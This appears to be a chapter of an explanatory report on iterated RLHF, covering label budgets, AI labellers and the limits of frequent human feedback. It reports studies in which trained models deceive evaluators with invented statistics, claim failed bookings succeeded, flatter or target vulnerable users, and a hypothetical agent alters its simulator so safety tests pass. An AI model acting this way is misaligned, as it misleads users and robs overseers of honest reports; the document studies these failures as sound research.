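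A team can get a similar warning by comparing the policy's scores with those of the labelled data. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, the policies kept recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the labelled responses, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. More labels from the harmlessness task would not have fixed this. Workers had tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response each time, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

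The most serious warning comes when the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new policy and they don't. The reward model's win rate can overstate the predicted preference because it counts how often the new response scores higher, regardless of the margin. If the new response leads by 0.2 points on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose it only 55% of the time. In all six of Nie and colleagues' pre-launch comparisons, the reward-model win rate was 2 to 7 percentage points above the human one, but the versions were still improving. A better check is to compare the average predicted probability with how often people choose the new response. About 400 human comparisons are enough to tell a 55% preference from an even split.

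In each new batch of feedback for Llama 2, Meta's annotators compared responses from the new policy with responses from the previous one. The same labels trained the next reward model and showed whether the last round had helped, so checking for improvement required almost no extra labelling.

Responses can get worse during training for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from responses before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. They addressed this by cleaning up the prompts.

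### Choosing what to label

Since labels are limited, it matters which pairs people see. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the reward model gives response A a probability p of beating response B, the information a label provides about the gap between their scores is proportional to p(1 − p). A label is therefore most informative when p is 50%, and provides about a fifth as much information when p is 95%.

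Following this rule strictly would be a mistake, because p comes from the reward model itself. Suppose the model overrates an exploit by 5 points and compares it with an otherwise equal response. It predicts that people will choose the exploit 99.3% of the time, so under the rule this pair counts as about 38 times less informative than one with a predicted 50/50 split, even though it is the pair the team most needs people to see. Some of the labels should therefore go to a random sample of the policy's responses. Christiano and colleagues also found that choosing the pairs their predictors disagreed on sometimes did worse than choosing at random, which is another reason for caution.

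Meta's teams used simpler methods. For both Llama 2 and Llama 3, annotators compared responses from two different models, which makes the responses more likely to differ in a useful way. For Llama 3, Meta also discarded comparisons in which the annotator had only a slight preference. This doesn't save money, since the annotator has already made the comparison, but it removes the comparisons that are hardest to learn from. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time when the annotator saw almost no difference.

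Nie and colleagues removed response pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to reward those features. They also compared two sets of prompts for reinforcement learning, starting from the same checkpoint. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. A prompt includes the chatbot's earlier turns, so prompts from older conversations contain text written by an older policy.

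They selected the ones among these prompts where the reward model gave the policy's responses widely differing scores. They had tried choosing the prompts with the lowest average score, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality.

Having several people judge every training pair seems to be a poor use of labels, at least for matters of taste. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed (71.0% against 70.9%), with a third as many judgements. Extra annotators are more useful for labelling the test set.

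### AI labellers and automatic checks

A language model can also compare the responses. It is cheap, and fast enough to label a whole round in a day, but its errors can be harder to remove than a person's. If three people each judge a pair correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of the same AI labeller tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority may still be right only 80% of the time.

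A reward model trained on an AI labeller's verdicts learns the labeller's errors, including any bias towards length or flattery. As with a gold model, these errors can't be found by checking against the labeller's own verdicts. The obvious way to find them is to have people regularly label a random sample of the current policy's outputs. In Meta's 2023 tests for Llama 2, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators' choices on about 58% of pairs, whereas the reward models Meta had trained on such choices agreed on 63% to 65% in the fields they were trained for. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an AI labeller still has to be checked on the kind of response it will judge.

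Some tasks can be checked without human judgment. Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model on code it had written did not help, and could make it worse. The team then ran the code, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. This produced roughly a million training dialogues without a human comparison for each one.

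General English made up 82% of Llama 3's human preference data, while coding made up 7%, and reasoning and tool use 6%. In March 2026, Nie and colleagues still made the same distinction between checkable tasks and conversation. Their models, built from Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 2025, show that human-preference reward models remained in use for a product with millions of users, but not how much such reward models contribute to the most capable systems of 2026.

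### A label budget

The rarer the fault a team wants to catch, the more labels each round needs. If a fault affects 1% of responses, people have to judge about 500 randomly matched pairs to get ten in which only one response has the fault. If it affects 0.1%, they have to judge about 5,000.

Suppose a team collects 10,000 training comparisons per round, with one judgement each, and has three people judge each of 1,000 test pairs. That makes 13,000 judgements per round. Suppose also that the team runs six rounds, that each labeller works 30 hours a week, and that an hour of labelling costs $30 including overheads, though real prices vary.

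| Time per judgement | Hours per round | Labellers needed to finish in a week | Cost of six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 217 | 8 | $39,000 |
| 10 minutes | 2,167 | 73 | $390,000 |
| 1 hour | 13,000 | 434 | $2.3 million |

If each judgement takes a minute, a small team can collect enough feedback. This fits Anthropic's experience, where roughly 20 crowdworkers at one stage supplied about 80% of the data. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $2.1 million at three minutes each and $30 an hour.

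More frequent rounds cost more even if the number of training labels stays the same. Spreading the 60,000 training comparisons over 60 rounds instead of six would require ten times as many test judgements, raising the total from 78,000 to 240,000. The team would also have to retrain both networks 60 times. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes large batches because updating a language model is expensive. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls the repeated procedure effective but "expensive and time-consuming".

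When a judgement takes an hour, the hourly rate is likely to rise too, because the labeller may need to be a programmer or a doctor. At $100 an hour, the six rounds would cost $7.8 million. A large developer could afford that, but finding 434 qualified people for the same week is harder. The eight labellers who were enough for one-minute judgements would need about a year to finish one round. In one week, they would produce 240 judgements. A fault that affects 1% of responses would appear in only one of the two responses in about five of those pairs, and a rarer fault would probably not appear.

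When training Llama 3 on long documents, some of them over 100,000 tokens, Meta found human annotation largely impractical because reading them was so slow and tedious. It used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write most of these training examples instead.

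## When is frequent human feedback not enough?

Frequent feedback moves a reward model toward whatever labellers approve, and labellers can only judge what the policy has already produced. Frequent feedback therefore does little to correct mistakes that labellers share, and it comes too late to prevent irreversible ones.

The critic who defended local accuracy against Gleave granted the first point from the start. RLHF does need people whom the policy can't fool.

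### Labellers who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people resist being fooled on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

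For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team imitated a hurried labeller. Programmers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

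After PPO training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness had barely changed, but approval had risen. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgements, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after (%) |
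|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance when judging the trained model's output. They hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the initial model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

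Wen and colleagues ran a single round and did not retrain the reward model on the new judgements, but a second round would have collected labels of the same kind. Before training with the task-specific reward model, one labeller approves 41% of wrong answers. After training, one labeller approves 65%. If all wrong answers are equally convincing and labellers err independently, a majority of three would approve 37% before training and 72% after. Once each labeller is more likely than not to approve a wrong answer, adding labellers makes the majority more likely to approve it.

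The models were small and the time limits short, and labellers with an hour per answer might do much better. When the team trained models on true correctness instead of human judgements, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem lay in the judgements used as the reward, and that better judgements would help.

### Ratings from users

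*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a chatbot trained on feedback from new conversations in every round. Simulated users talked to the current version of the chatbot, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A method called KTO then trained the chatbot directly on those ratings. The simulated users themselves rewarded bad behaviour. This was not over-optimisation in the strict sense, because there was no separate reward model to exploit.

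In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted that encouragement. The chatbot had safety training and almost never did such things at the start, but it learned to do them within a few rounds of feedback.

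At first every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could get a good rating from them. Williams and colleagues then lowered the share of such users in the therapy conversations to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise gameable users from the description of their character, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of missing the gameable users entirely. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

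Language models simulated all the users, and Williams and colleagues accept that the ratings don't represent most real people. They also point out that paid labellers are harder to target, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. The 2% result is therefore a stronger warning about user ratings than about the comparisons that most RLHF relies on.

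OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that the problem can reach a real product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes in the update, one of which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

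A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward but 3 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points lower overall. If they make up 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

Before launch, OpenAI's behaviour tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

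The trial had given OpenAI fresh human feedback on the model it was about to release, and the feedback was favourable. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped. The useful warning came from a few people who spent time with the model and judged its behaviour, and OpenAI has since said it will block launches on the basis of such judgements even when user trials look good. The episode also partly supports the optimists, because the company found and reversed the problem within days. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the damage came from user ratings alone.

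### Helping people judge

If labellers miss errors, developers can give them better tools. Wen and colleagues list several that researchers had tried by 2024, including splitting a task into smaller parts, generating tests for a program, having a model write a critique, and having two models debate. Khan and colleagues reported in a debate study that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. But according to Wen and colleagues, most researchers had not tested these tools on subtle, misleading errors. A tool that helps people find a model's ordinary mistakes may help less once training has removed the mistakes people usually notice.

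The team also tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and their probe separated good code from bad almost perfectly. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after the team tried to improve it.

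Williams and colleagues used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in some scenarios, and no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, with remarks about the weather in New York. The filter rarely flagged these remarks. A person who hadn't seen that the booking tool had failed might not have objected to them either.

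*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* anticipated this limit. An assistant can help people catch outputs that would otherwise fool them, but not outputs that also fool the assistant. Suppose a labeller approves 65% of wrong answers and an assistant misses 20%, with independent errors. Together they let through 13%, far fewer than the labeller alone. But those answers still earn the full reward, so training makes them more common, and the labeller and assistant have to improve as the policy does.

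### Policies that change faster than people can label

Gleave expected developers to keep collecting labels during training, but he doubted whether enough would arrive before the policy found the next exploit. His doubt depended on what the policy had to learn through reinforcement learning.

Gleave argued that RLHF has so far mostly brought out behaviour that the base model could already produce. This takes relatively little training, and larger base models make it easier because they already represent more tasks well. But a base model learns from human writing, which Gleave thought would limit it to roughly the level of the best people whose writing it was trained on. To get a system that is much better than people at a task, a developer would need many more steps of reinforcement learning. Fresh human judgements for all of those steps would cost too much, so the developer would rely on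 the reward model and the policy would hack it.

His critic doubted that the extra training would be necessary. A model may need to be more capable than any one person to predict the writing of many different people. If so, bringing out its existing abilities could be enough to take it past human level. He also thought a hackable reward model would only mean that more labels were needed. RLHF was commercially popular and seemed to need fewer labels as models grew, so he expected companies to keep making it more efficient.

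Gleave mostly accepted this description for iterated RLHF, but thought the cost could be enormous. The cost depends on whether the reward model generalises from each correction or needs a separate one for nearly every exploit. Suppose a policy could find 1,000 kinds of exploit during training, and developers collect labels weekly. If each round removes one kind, removing them all takes 19 years. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining kinds, only one is left after about 15 months.

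Neither offered measurements that could settle the question. Gleave pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left models easy to attack, and saw no reason why the accidental version in RLHF would do better. But adversarial training has to cope with any input an attacker can construct, which is far more than local accuracy requires. In Wolf's simulated study, retraining helped less after the third round, but the policy was small and not learning an ability beyond its labeller's.

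The evidence since 2023 favours Gleave on whether DPO also over-optimises. His critic suggested that DPO would avoid the problem altogether because it has no separate reward model. Gleave suspected that reward hacking would remain in a less visible form, and proposed testing this with the methods of Gao and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues later ran such a test and found that DPO does over-optimise.

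Frequent feedback also works less well for reinforcing new abilities than for correcting exploits. Labellers can mark down an exploit once it becomes common. But if the base model would write an excellent solution once in a million tries, a batch of 2,000 labelled responses will almost certainly not contain one. The reward model has to give the solution a high score without having been trained on a label for anything like it. If it doesn't, training won't make the solution more common, and labellers will never see it. This failure is harmless in itself, but it gives the developer a reason to train harder against the existing reward model, which is the situation Gleave was worried about.

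Checkable rewards remove some of this burden, but they work only as well as the checks. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came entirely from automatic tests, and the policy learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem.

### Errors that outlast their correction

Gleave's main worry would remain even if labels were cheap. He pictured training as a path through a space of possible programs. If training starts from a harmless program and rewards only good behaviour, it may plausibly reach a more capable program that is still harmless. If it rewards bad behaviour for a while, it may strengthen some part of the network that works against the developer. Later labels could remove that part, or train it to behave well whenever labellers are likely to notice bad behaviour.

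His critic saw little danger in this, because a policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit reward-model errors. He expected the errors to appear early, when the results are merely annoying, and companies to want to fix them. He also doubted that exploiting a series of different errors would much affect how the policy behaves elsewhere. But he listed, as one way he could be wrong, that a model might learn to lie by practising on its reward model.

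To avoid the risk, Gleave suggested going back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer trains the policy against the current reward model and has people judge the result. If they reject it, the developer discards that policy, retrains the reward model on the new judgements, and trains again from the last approved checkpoint. This can continue until people approve the result, which becomes the next checkpoint. The failed attempts supply labels, but the final policy is never trained on the rewards they received.

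Gleave expected this procedure to use labels much less efficiently than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the slowdown to measure how much of a handicap poor robustness is. If each stage takes three attempts, the developer does three times as much policy training and discards two thirds of it. His critic asked what safety the procedure would add beyond a more accurate reward model. It adds none if short-lived errors do no lasting damage, so its value depends on the same disagreement about whether they do.

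Repeating a stage until people approve the result selects for policies that people approve, including faulty ones that look sound. Suppose that half of all attempts are sound, labellers catch the faults in another 40%, and the remaining 10% are faulty but convincing. One approved policy in six will then be faulty, compared with one in two if the developer always accepted the first attempt. On a harder task, perhaps only 5% of attempts are sound, labellers reject 85%, and 10% are faulty but convincing. The developer then needs nearly seven attempts per stage on average, and two approved policies in three are faulty.

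More recent experiments suggest that learned reward hacking can spread to other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in an environment designed to induce reward hacking, then tested them for other kinds of misbehaviour. Models that learned to hack the reward behaved worse on those tests than before, and training in an environment that was harder to hack reduced the effect. This independently replicates a result Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025).

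Inoculation prompting also reduced the spread. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and the model is then less likely to show that behaviour when the instruction is absent. In another study of the method, Anthropic found that it was hard to predict which instructions would work best, and that the benefit sometimes shrank with longer training.

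The result of a second remedy in *Shallow Beliefs* is closer to what Gleave feared. The researchers first fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to implant a belief that was supposed to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. So a model can pass tests for a desired belief and still generalise badly from later training.

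These results suggest that reward hacking can cause more than a loss of efficiency. But they don't show that ordinary over-optimisation in RLHF has the same effect, because the rewards in these experiments did not come from models of human preferences. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the effect depends partly on whether the training prompt permits the hack. Cheating on a task may therefore spread to other behaviour more than padding a summary does, since a request for a summary doesn't forbid a few extra sentences.

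Williams and colleagues' evidence is closer to RLHF, since their rewards imitated users' opinions. Harmful behaviour learned on one topic consistently spread to other topics within the same scenario, and often to different scenarios. When the team mixed standard safety data into every round, the chatbot did better on safety benchmarks but remained almost as harmful in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training set. The safety data seems to have hidden the fault without removing it. However, the users kept rewarding the harmful behaviour throughout, whereas Gleave asked what remains after the rewards have stopped.

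### Failures that nobody can afford once

Labelling a random sample of responses can put an upper bound on how often a policy fails, but it can't show that the policy never fails. If 10,000 randomly chosen responses contain no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that takes a million actions a day would cause about 300 disasters a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, people would have to judge about 3 billion responses without finding a disaster, and the system would have to behave the same way in use as it did in the sample.

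Gleave's critic limited his argument to cases where no single output matters very much. For cases where one does, he noted that a reward model could check each output before it takes effect, as long as it never gave a decent score to a very bad output. But that requirement applies even to the worst output the policy could produce, so it brings back much of the need for global robustness.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that such failures are to be expected when a capable enough agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then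 alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be safer, because the operators would reject its changes.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's true preferences that a proxy reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\geq\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

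The left side is the information in bits. On the right, $V^{\dagger}$ is the lowest average true reward that doesn't count as catastrophic. $\overline V$ and $\overline\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best objective chosen without knowledge of people's preferences. Bern(v) is a yes-or-no event with probability v, so the divergence measures how much better the agent has to do than it would with that objective. For each outcome, the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about is averaged over possible environments, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

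The proxy has to rank enough good outcomes correctly that at least one of them is attainable, because any single one may turn out to be impossible. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the proxy has to rank about a thousand of them correctly.

If the safety threshold is 0.5 and $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If, in addition, no outcome can be reached with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits of information. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so feedback from comparisons alone would take at least 4 billion of them, nearly 3,000 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. Marklund and colleagues suggest that their coding agent would need far more information, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

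The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact policy that maximises the proxy, which no present training method achieves. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people dislike one blackout gives no information about the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. But if even one group is broad enough for a capable agent to reach it half the time, the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is at most 2, and the requirement in the example falls from 4 billion bits to about 8. The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on how widely human preferences generalise. Reward models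 also start from networks trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so labels don't have to supply all the information.

A third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that, however few bits the proxy contains, there is some proxy that, with a limited amount of optimisation, does better than a policy with no information, as long as some uninformed policies are better than others. The optimisation is limited by a KL penalty, much like the one in RLHF. The theorem proves that a safe and useful amount of optimisation exists, but doesn't show a developer how to find it.

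All three theorems assume that the designer specifies the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that updating the proxy as people watch the agent would reduce how much the designer needs to specify in advance, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. To prevent a blackout in the grid example, an engineer would have to review the first loosened threshold before it caused one.
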